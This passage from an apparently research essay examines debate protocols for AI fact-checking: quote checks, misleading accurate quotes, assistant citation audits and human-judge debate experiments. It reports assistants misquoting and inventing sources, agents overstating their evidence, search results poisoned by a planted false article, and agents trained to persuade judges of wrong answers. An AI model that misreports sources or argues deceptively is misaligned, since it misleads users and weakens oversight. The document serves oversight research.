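*Verifiable by Design* (2024), which trains models to quote more, scores a text by the share of its overlapping 25-character strings that occur somewhere in a trusted collection. This partial score works as a measure of how much a model quotes, but it is too forgiving to replace a pass-or-fail check in a debate. A 300-character quote contains 276 such strings, and changing "not" to "now" breaks at most 25 of them, so a quote with its meaning reversed still scores more than 90%.

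### Three quotes from one trial

Suppose a trial report on Supplement S contains these sentences: "The trial enrolled 200 adults and ran for one winter. Participants who took the supplement caught half as many colds as those who took the placebo. We later found that the pharmacy had swapped the two groups' labels."

| Quote offered | Quote check | Is it a fair account of the trial? |
|---|---|---|
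| "The trial enrolled 200 adults and ran for one winter." | Verified | Yes |
| "The trial enrolled 200 children and ran for one winter." | Unverified | No, one word is wrong |
| "Participants who took the supplement caught half as many colds as those who took the placebo." | Verified | No, the next sentence reverses it |

The check rejects the quote with "children" because the altered sentence isn't in the report. It accepts the third quote because it is copied word for word. But the pharmacy had swapped the labels, so the people who actually took the supplement caught twice as many colds, and the proponent has used an accurate quote to support the opposite of what the trial found. Constrained generation would have allowed this quote too.

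Neither method prevents a debater from cutting a quote short. If a report says "the supplement prevented colds in mice", a debater can quote "the supplement prevented colds", which matches the report word for word but omits that the result was in mice.

### How much to show

If software displayed the sentences on either side of every quote, the judge would see that the pharmacy had swapped the labels, and the opponent would not have to use its only counter-quote to show this. The opponent should also be able to open more of the same document without using up its counter-quote, because a correction may be at the foot of the page and a retraction may be on another page.

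The judge also needs the date of each quote's source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit by public broadcasters that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) published with the BBC, gives an example. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source.

Debate rules can set a minimum length for quotes and a maximum length for arguments. A debater allowed to quote a single word can find "ineffective" on almost any medical website. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which models propose quoted findings for and against a claim and another model audits them. Each quote must be an unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. Khan and colleagues limited each debater's argument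 to 150 words a round for three rounds, in debates about stories that typically ran to 7,000 tokens.

An upper limit on quote length saves the judge time, but it also gives debaters an excuse to cut qualifications. GopherCite's training may have encouraged such cuts, since its instructions for raters favoured answers that required less reading and gave shorter evidence as an example. Debaters would have less reason to trim if the text surrounding a quote did not count towards their limit.

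A rule that quotes must be unbroken also forbids ellipses, which can hide context or restore it. One of GopherCite's worked examples used an ellipsis to join "The balance sheet" to "best demonstrates the basic accounting equation", which came two sentences later. This was fair because the later sentence was still about the balance sheet, but the same kind of cut could attach one subject to a statement about another. Another example quoted a page that listed the extreme points of Europe and then those of mainland Europe. The quote kept the heading "Mainland Europe" and skipped to the southernmost point, Punta de Tarifa in Spain. Without the heading, a reader might have taken this for the southernmost point of all Europe, which the page gave as Cape Trypiti in Greece. If the protocol allows ellipses, the software should check each fragment separately, confirm that the fragments are in the right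 order, and let the judge see what the debater left out.

A table entry such as "12%" can't be interpreted without its row, column and unit, so a debater should quote the headings along with the number. The software should match both to the table itself, because text extracted from a table can run neighbouring cells together.

For a source in another language, the software can match only the original words. The judge should see the original and the translation together, with a note that the check does not cover the translation. Small changes in wording can matter. For example, when the Spanish broadcaster RTVE asked ChatGPT about Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT said that her possible successor Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". A translator could make the same change and the original quote would still pass the check, so the opponent must be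 able to dispute the translation.

Publishers also edit web pages, so an accurate quote may later fail a check against the live page. The protocol should save a dated copy when a debater first quotes a page, and use that copy for all further checks. The judge still needs the live version, because the publisher may have corrected an error that remains in the saved copy. A saved copy would also distinguish a deleted page from one that never existed. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which took part in the EBU audit, worried that invented links to its site would make readers think it had removed articles.

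### What a match leaves open

Xu, Li and Sheng presented a fact-checking system called GAVEL in 2026. It requires debaters to tie each part of a claim to explicit evidence and uses a program to check the quotes. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, GAVEL's developers acknowledge that this program can confirm only that the quoted words exist, and that a debater may still misstate what they mean.

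Some of GopherCite's comparison conditions show how large the difference can be. Menick and colleagues paired the same correct, human-written answers to Natural Questions with different real passages, all of which would pass a quote check.

| Passage shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of that article | 19.1% |
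| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| Passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

Menick and colleagues trained their reward model to judge relevance using pairs in which the same answer appeared once with a supporting quote and once with random sentences. This should help a model reject irrelevant quotes, but it doesn't train the model to reject quotes that are relevant and misleading, such as the one about the swapped groups.

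Lawyers face a similar problem when a judgment is real and on the right topic but does not support the claim it is cited for. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests a prompt that tells a model to first check any quoted words against the cited page. The model must then decide whether that page supports the specific claim, and reject the citation if the page only discusses the same area of law.

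A quote can also be accurate but attributed to the wrong person. In the EBU audit, ChatGPT said that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited source correctly attributed those words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. A string match would pass this quote unless the protocol also required the debater to identify the speaker.

A quote can match its source exactly even when the source is unreliable, and GopherCite passed documents to the model regardless of where they came from. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports an audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The audit found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard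 sells reliability labels, so it has an interest in the problem. Satire is also a problem. When Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on a comic radio segment. The judge should at least see who publishes a source and what kind of page it is, and the opponent can raise any other doubts about its reliability.

Finally, the model may not have based its answer on the quote. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that it had, and GopherCite wrote its claim before the quote, so it could answer from memory and then find support. This matters little to a judge deciding whether Supplement S prevents colds, because a good trial is good evidence however the model arrived at its claim, but it could mislead a user who takes the quote as a sign of how the model reasons and trusts its next answer accordingly.

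### How often deployed assistants get citations wrong

Audits of deployed systems have found invented sources, misquotes, and real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. The error rates are hard to compare because some audits count links and others count whole answers.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by commercial models and research agents (which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations) were fabricated. Software can find most of these fabricated addresses by trying to open them.

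The EBU audit has the best figures on misquotation. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 responses. Of the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with quotation, meaning that the words did not match the cited source or the response named the wrong speaker. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

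When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's bin workers had gone on strike, it gave three faulty quotes. Two appeared to be made up. In the third, Perplexity changed a union leader's words from "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Checking for an exact string match in the source text would have caught all three.

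Checking that a cited page exists would not show whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an earlier benchmark in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. That benchmark assumed the links worked. If a system invents 10% of its links and 90% of the others support their claims, only 81% of its citations are both real and supportive.

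The EBU found significant sourcing problems in 31% of responses. These included claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no source, and false or unverifiable statements about where information came from. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its responses. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which the EBU suggested may have led Gemini to credit them without linking to anything they had published.

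The EBU figures are for models that are now well out of date, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the journalists were judging how assistants treated work by the journalists' own employers. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of responses with significant sourcing problems in the BBC's tests fell to 10–15% for three of the assistants but stayed at about 47% for Gemini.

Only 39% of the responses in the EBU audit contained a direct quote, so a quote check would have had nothing to test in the rest. If the protocol requires a quote for every claim, the software can check each one and reject invented or altered quotes before the debate begins. The opponent can then concentrate on real quotes that are misleading.

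## Finding the quotes that count against a claim

After software removes the invented quotes, the remaining quotes are real, but some are fair and others misleading. The opponent must find what the proponent left out and choose the passage that would do most to correct the judge's view of the claim. This deliberate search for faults is called red-teaming, a term from military exercises in which part of an army plays the enemy.

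### Red-teaming the evidence

DeepMind automated another kind of red-teaming the month before it announced GopherCite. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot built on Gopher. A classifier trained to recognise offensive text then found tens of thousands of offensive replies from the chatbot.

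Irving, who worked on the study, described the method to AXRP. The attacking model could start from a prompt as simple as "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and write roughly a million questions. The team strengthened the attacker by training it further on questions that had drawn bad replies, or by reinforcement learning with the classifier's score as the reward. The attacker could fail most of the time, because only its successes mattered. The classifier could raise false alarms, because people could check whatever it flagged, but it had to catch most of the bad replies.

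An opponent can look for counter-quotes in the same wasteful way, collecting hundreds of passages and offering the judge one, but it has no equivalent of the classifier for choosing which one. Anyone can recognise an insult by reading it, whereas to recognise a misleading quote the opponent has to work out what the claim asserts, how much of that the quote establishes, and what other documents add. The 2022 result is good evidence that automated search for failures is practical, but little evidence that models can tell when a quote misleads.

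The opponent could start by writing down what the claim asserts, how strongly, and what finding would defeat it. If the claim is that Supplement S halves the risk of a cold, a trial that found a 5% reduction would defeat it, but a trial that found headaches as a side effect would not. The opponent would then search the rest of the quoted document and other sources for passages that contradict the claim or undermine the quote. It would put the promising ones through the quote check and discard any that address a different question, such as a trial of another supplement. It would then present the most damaging passage with a short explanation of why it matters, or report that it found nothing.

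### How a real quote misleads

Which search works depends on what is wrong with the quote. This isn't known in advance, so the opponent has to try each of the searches in the table.

| What is wrong with the quote | Where the opponent should search | Counter-quote that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The proponent cut it from its context | The rest of the same document, including notes and corrections | The sentence that reverses or limits the quoted one |
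| It is unrepresentative | Reviews of the subject and other studies of the same question | A review or a larger study with a different result |
| It is out of date | The newest documents on the subject, and retraction notices | A later, dated statement that replaces it |
| Its source is unreliable | Independent records of the same fact, and pages about the publisher | A record that contradicts it, or evidence that the publisher invents stories |
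| It comes from fiction or satire | The page's title, headings and description of itself | The line that identifies the page as a story, a joke or an advertisement |
| It is too weak for the claim | The document's account of its methods and limits | The passage that states what the source actually tested |

The opponent may not need a counter-quote if the proponent's quote is too weak to support the claim. If the proponent claims that Supplement S prevents colds in everybody and quotes a trial of young soldiers, the opponent can point to the word "soldiers" and save its quote for something else.

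Unrepresentative quotes are the hardest to expose, because a typical passage doesn't describe the rest of the evidence. A single contrary trial may also be unrepresentative, so the opponent should first look for a review that counts how many trials found each result. A sentence such as "nine of the eleven trials found no effect" is much more informative to the judge than a quote from one of the nine.

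Whether a quote counts against a claim can depend on the date the claim is about. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida. The system's web search found that the chief had recently died, which counted against the claim, but the correct answer in the test set was still "supported" because it reflected an earlier date. Since each verdict was right at some time, a proponent should state the date for which a claim is meant to hold, so that the opponent knows whether a newer document refutes it.

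Attacks on a source's reliability are easy to abuse. Nearly every newspaper has printed corrections, so an opponent could quote one against almost any article. An independent record that contradicts the quoted statement is better evidence, because it bears on the claim itself. The opponent should use a passage about the publisher only if it gives a reason to doubt the quoted statement.

### Choosing the most damaging passage

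In their 2019 experiments with reading exams, Perez and colleagues had already built agents that chose sentences to persuade a judge of an assigned answer, without needing the right answer. A search agent tried every sentence of the passage on a judge model and kept the sentence s that gave its assigned answer i the highest probability, p(i | s, Q, A), where Q is the question and A is the set of options. It could repeat the process to add more sentences. A learned agent was trained to predict a sentence's effect on the judge from the text, so it did not have to run the judge when choosing.

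The learned agent was better at persuading people, who chose its assigned answer 42.0% of the time after reading its best sentence, compared with 38.4% for a search agent that consulted the same judge model. Perez and colleagues suggest that direct search sometimes finds a sentence that sways the judge model through some quirk but doesn't persuade people. The learned agent had no such advantage on a second set of questions, about dialogues, where there was much less training data. An opponent that tests counter-quotes on a model before showing them to a person still risks choosing quotes that sway only the model.

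The sentences that human annotators picked led readers to the assigned answer 41.6% of the time, and the learned agent's sentences were about as persuasive. In one short dialogue, agents found a sentence for each of three competing answers, and each sentence made the judge model more than 99% confident in its answer.

Better persuasion did not always help the reader. On the dialogue questions, one search agent was better than another at supporting wrong answers (38.7% against 34.6%) and worse at supporting right ones (79.4% against 82.5%). People who read the sentences chosen for all the answers together scored 75.0% with the first agent and 83.8% with the second. They scored 79.1% with sentences that a simple program chose for their similarity to the question. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 100 questions, but it makes sense that an opponent unusually good at arguing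 for false answers can leave a judge worse off than an ordinary search would.

### Reading the sources the proponent cited

The easiest place to look for a counter-quote is in the documents the proponent has already cited. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) shows how much an opponent might find there. It examines research agents' reports for "smoothing", meaning conclusions more decisive than the cited documents support. A smoothed claim has some support, so a reader who checks a citation may well find a sentence that agrees with it.

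The method starts by extracting each report's main conclusions. One model then searches every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another, the skeptic, searches the same documents for evidence against it. A further step groups the passages by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

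The instructions to the skeptic are a good model for instructing an opponent. They require verbatim quotes, a label for each finding, and only one entry per finding, so the skeptic can't list the same result more than once. For the claim "Supplement S usually prevents colds, though less reliably in smokers", a trial in which the supplement failed for most people would be a "counter". A trial in which it failed for smokers would be a "concession-match", because the claim already includes that exception. A trial in which another supplement worked would be a "rival-win", which would count against the claim only if the claim were that Supplement S works better than its rivals.

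Singha Roy and colleagues also told the skeptic that an empty list is a good answer. An opponent that must always object will object to true claims as well as false ones, so the judge will learn little from the fact that it objected. If the opponent is allowed to report finding nothing, an empty list gives the judge some information, although how much depends on how often the opponent finds the counter-quotes that exist.

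The judge model is instructed to weigh a counter-quote according to the wording of the claim. Isolated failures would defeat "X always works" but not "X can work". Evidence against "X generally works" has to show how common the failures are. The judge is also told not to infer anything from the number of items on each side, because the counts can mislead. For one claim, that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models, the two passes extracted 61 supporting items and 77 against. At least one of the 77 reported only that a different method had also produced a strong reasoning model, which is consistent with the claim.

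The table gives results for 65 questions about AI research. A score of 3 or more means a claim lacks an important qualification, and a score of 4 or more means its conclusion needs to be substantially narrowed or replaced.

| Research agent | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
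| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These scores depend on the judge model. Two of the researchers scored 73 claims themselves, and the first gave at least a 3 to 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or more. On average, the judge scored Luna more favorably than this researcher did and Gemini Deep Research less favorably, so the table may exaggerate the difference between them. Even so, an opponent would have plenty of material to use in a debate.

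One recurring fault was to extend a result beyond the conditions it was tested under. For example, a report claimed that a family of image-recognition models was less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), but the evidence showed that these models could be more prone to it when training data were scarce. Another fault was to combine several findings into a conclusion that none of the sources had tested. A counter-quote that gives the original conditions can correct the first fault. For the second, the opponent has to explain that a step is missing, and there may be no passage to quote that points this out.

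The agents often had not read what they cited. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 pages. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to match its claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 25%. With only the instructions, it fell to 44%, and with only the documents, to 51%. Luna's share fell from 29% to 12% with both. An opponent that reads whole documents should therefore have an advantage over a proponent that has read only snippets.

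They also tested whether the extracted passages helped Sonnet 5 revise its reports. Its scores on criteria written by experts rose by 12.0 points with the passages, 9.7 with the full documents, and 1.1 with neither. The passages were about a fifth as long as the documents. However, the passages also contained supporting evidence, not only the skeptic's findings, and the test does not show how many counter-quotes the skeptic missed.

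A skeptic who searches only the cited documents can restore context and correct overstatement, but can't find a later trial that the proponent didn't cite. To find one, the skeptic has to search the open web.

### Searching as the argument develops

An opponent can begin its wider search before or after it sees the proponent's quote. If it sees the quote first, it can target the quote's weaknesses and look up its source, but it may focus only on the study the proponent chose. An opponent that starts with only the claim is more likely to find a separate body of evidence. It makes sense for the opponent to search once before seeing the quote and again afterwards.

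PROClaim, a fact-checking system modelled on a court, comes close to this. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, tested it on 120 claims about COVID-19, using a collection of medical abstracts. Before the debate, a model writes one query to find support for the claim and another to find evidence against it. Each side then sees what the other's query returned. The system rates each document from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and multiplies the two ratings. It admits documents that score above 0.5 and marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed. An abstract rated 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for credibility scores 0.45, so the two sides may use it only as disputed evidence.

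The search continues during the debate. In each round, both sides name a gap in their evidence and propose a query to fill it, and a presiding model refines the query. To keep the sides from finding the same thing repeatedly, the system compares each new document d with those it already has:

novelty(d) = 1 − (highest similarity between d and any earlier document).

It rejects documents with a novelty below 0.2. *MAD-Fact* (2025) uses a simpler rule that a new query may not repeat an old one. *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025) has agents debate the search itself. One agent argues that the retrieved documents are enough, and a challenger argues that they are not and suggests better queries.

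PROClaim judged 81.7% of 120 claims correctly. Without new searches during the debate, it judged 74.2% correctly, or nine fewer claims. Removing the searches also raised agreement among its three judge models. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Judges who see less evidence can agree more while making more mistakes, so their agreement is a poor sign that the opponent has searched enough.

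The version without new searches also allowed at most three rounds of debate instead of ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. The full system's accuracy varied from 79% to 95% over three runs, a wider spread than the difference between the two versions. A single call to GPT-5-mini, with about 19 retrieved documents and no debate, got 85.8% right, five claims more than PROClaim got with an average of 67.5 documents. Chowdhury and colleagues also counted "inconclusive" verdicts as "supported", so a claim passed whenever the side attacking it failed to convince the panel. PROClaim is a useful design for an opponent's search, but these results don't show that a debate was needed.

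Tool-MAD, the system that looked up the Fort Myers police chief, also searches again in each round. Its two agents have no assigned sides. Each gives a verdict on the claim, reads the other's answer, rewrites its query, then searches and answers again. If they still disagree after three rounds, a judge model decides the verdict. Rewriting the query can make a vague search precise. For a claim about the baseball player Mel Ott, the first queries found only figures for single seasons. A later query for "total career RBIs" (runs batted in) found the career total of 1,860, which settled the claim.

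Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four collections, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. Rewriting the queries improved accuracy by 0 to 2.5 percentage points, which is at most five claims per collection and could easily be chance. Having one agent search a fixed copy of Wikipedia and the other search the live web made a larger difference.

| Search tools | Average accuracy over four collections |
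|---|---|
| Both agents search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Both agents search the web | 62.9% |
| One searches each | 71.0% |

The mixed pair scored 5.5 to 11 points higher than the better matched pair on all four collections. Jeong and colleagues think that agents with the same tool retrieve overlapping documents and so miss the same things. If they are right, a developer with limited time should give the opponent its own source of documents before teaching it to write better queries.

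### When both sides search the same results

A shared search engine is most dangerous when its first result is false. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary versions of the web, with more than 15,000 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. They asked the models questions and let them search without limit. In one condition, they put a single plausible but false article at the top of the first set of results and left all the true articles available.

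With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the other five models tested also did worse. GPT-5 hardly searched more, making 6.6 calls to its search and reading tools per question instead of 6.5. The models' stated confidence stayed high. The questions were answerable, since a small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. All six models are now old, and newer ones may resist better, but the attack's ease matters because companies and campaigners already work to reach the top of real search results.

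Shah and Ozgur tested single agents. An opponent told to disagree might look further, but the same false article could still corrupt a debate. If the proponent uses it to support a false claim, an opponent that trusts the same first result will find nothing wrong, and its silence will make the claim look stronger. If the proponent's claim is true, the article gives the opponent a counter-quote that passes the quote check. Two sides that use the same search results are therefore only partly independent, however strongly they disagree. *Debating Truth* (2025) credits opposing debaters with misreading fewer sources and overlooking less evidence than other fact-checking systems, but it leaves heavily polluted evidence to future work.

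Separate search tools would help, and so would a rule that each side must look past the first few results. The false articles often cited invented studies that no other article mentioned, while several independent articles supported each true answer. An opponent could search for a cited study by name and find no other mention of it. The opponent would then have no passage to quote, so the judge would need to see the query and the list of results.

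Using different models for the two sides is another way to make their searches less alike. In the 2022 red-teaming study, DeepMind used Gopher as both the target and the attacker. Irving explained to AXRP that a model of the same kind has matching abilities and some information about its target's weaknesses, but he also wanted to use a variety of other models as attackers. For quotes, variety seems more important, because copies of one model share errors and are likely to rely on the same bad page. The opponent should still be at least as capable as the proponent.

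### When the opponent cherry-picks

The opponent can mislead a judge in all the ways that the proponent can, and a thorough search makes this easier. Suppose Supplement S prevents colds, and 20 sound trials have tested it, each with a 10% chance of missing the effect. The chance that at least one trial missed it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An opponent that reads all 20 will therefore usually find a genuine counter-quote to the true claim that S prevents colds.

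The reply the proponent needs depends on what the opponent has done. If the opponent cut a sentence short, the proponent has to quote the rest. If the opponent quoted one of the few trials that found no effect, the proponent needs a review that pools all 20 trials, because after another successful trial the judge would still see only one trial against two. If the opponent's trial used a much smaller dose, the proponent should quote the dose from that same source. And if the counter-quote refutes a stronger claim than the proponent made, the proponent only has to point to the claim's wording. The first three replies need a second quote, which the single-quote protocol does not allow.

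The problem would be smaller if each side could see the documents the other had found, as in PROClaim. The proponent would then know about the 19 trials that the opponent passed over. PROClaim also has the two sides swap roles and repeat the entire debate, and the judges read both versions. Chowdhury and colleagues use the swap to check whether an agent treats evidence consistently or uses whatever suits its side. Without the swap, the pool of evidence shrank by a fifth and accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points, or five claims. Five claims are too few to be sure of the effect on accuracy, but the larger pool with the swap suggests that models find documents when arguing one side that they overlook when arguing the other.

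## Putting the exchange before a human judge

Once the opponent has chosen a counter-quote, a person reads both sides and decides. The protocol's designer must choose which side speaks first, how many turns each side gets, how much time the judge has, and whether the judge may ask questions or open the sources. Several research groups have tested debates on human judges since 2022. Some found that debate made no difference, while others found that it made judges about ten percentage points more accurate than hearing from one side.

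### Creating a judge who cannot check

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer but their judges can't. Most create an information gap by letting only the debaters read the source. The source usually comes from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The researchers keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right about half the time. General knowledge is little help because the events are fictional.

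An information gap reproduces only part of the problem. Someone who has read a story knows more about it than the judge but doesn't necessarily reason or persuade any better, while future models may have all three advantages.

Judges' accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. If they do better than people who had no help, the debate may have helped only by showing them relevant quotes. Giving other judges the same quotes without the arguments tests what the arguments add, and giving others a single adviser tests what the opponent adds. For factual claims, the most practical comparison is with ordinary search, which most people would otherwise use.

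*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison with a single adviser, called consultancy. The consultant argues unopposed for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The judge can ask questions but doesn't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice as much space as each debater, so that judges could read the same amount of argument in both conditions. They intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a system learns to sound right whether or not it is.

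The adviser in consultancy is wrong half the time, and few people would use such an adviser. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still be no better than a good assistant's plain answer.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

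The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between two answers. Some had only the story, some also had both sides' snippets, and some had the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the story. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments brought no clear improvement.

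A follow-up survey supported this finding. Workers who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case.

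Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid writers to produce a counter-argument to each of the earlier arguments, with further snippets. They tried out 32 judges, kept the 16 who performed best, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could abstain, and it paid to do so when they were less than 60% sure under one bonus scheme and less than 75% sure under the other. The table gives their answers after the second round.

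| What judges saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Snippets | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Snippets and arguments | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. The counter-arguments had not rescued the format.

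These two experiments provide little evidence against opposing quotes, though they are sometimes read as evidence against debate. In both, the main comparison group also had snippets, and in the first experiment the snippets helped. The judges could also open the story. With five minutes and several snippets to show them where to look, many could probably find the answer without a debater. The results suggest that written arguments add little for a judge who has good quotes and can look them up.

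### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues made the information gap much wider by not letting the judge open the story. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotes in yellow.

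The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Giving the right answer 80% scores about −0.3 before the deduction for extra rounds, while giving it 5% scores about −4.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The deduction discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

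Michael and colleagues ran the same two formats with people and with GPT-4 making the arguments. The judges were human throughout.

| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8%. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Judges of consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time, but they would on average have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, because they lost points for extra rounds and were too often confident when wrong.

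Debate had no advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 was a poor debater. It produced about a third as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also worse than humans at deceiving the judge when defending the wrong answer as a consultant. It succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for humans, so an opponent had less to contribute.

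The human result comes from a small group of experienced people who received feedback after every session, and the consultancies began about four months after the debates. The p-value is also calculated as if the sessions were independent, though the same people and stories recur. Michael and colleagues ran partial checks for these problems, but the ten-point advantage would be weak evidence if nobody had found it again.

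Khan and colleagues did find it again, this time with models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and a second model chose the most persuasive draft. A program checked the debaters' quotes. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 whose answers agreed with other judges' and who explained their decisions well. They didn't select judges for accuracy, because someone using debate on questions with unknown answers couldn't measure it.

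The judges made 953 decisions about 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment on 24 other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Before the main test, the team spent five weeks adjusting the set-up, and the judges had plenty of practice. In all of the team's experiments, judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates with GPT-4 models and fixed transcripts, which is reassuring because each experiment used different questions.

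Khan and colleagues also read every exchange that a judge had got wrong. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often missing a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. In the misjudged consultancies, the most common problem (74%) was that the judge could not get the consultant to reveal the passage that counted against its answer. An opponent removes that problem if it finds the passage, so debaters that search the story better should make human judges more accurate.

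### More persuasive debaters, and fewer words

A stronger debater is better at exposing lies but may also be better at telling them. To see which matters more, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

An ordinary Claude 2.1 debater is the baseline, with a rating of 0. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts has a rating of 141, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time if each defends the right answer equally often.

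Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When two copies of the same model debated, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The judge in these tests was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo that couldn't read the story. With the strongest set-up, it was right after 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 48% with no help and 92.5% when it could read the story.

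A smaller experiment suggests that the pattern also holds for human judges, who were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. This is some of the best evidence for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But picking the best of 16 drafts is a mild way to make a model persuasive, and all of these models had already received training that discourages lying. Training a model to win debates could produce dishonest tactics that this experiment could not have revealed.

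The same model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguments let the side with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their human experiments because people find quotes alone unnatural to read, and they did not repeat the comparison with human judges. In a survey of 16 of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

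This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with snippets, and it is a good reason to keep arguments short, but not to abolish them. A judge who sees two trials of Supplement S with different results may need someone to point out that one of them is too small to mean much.

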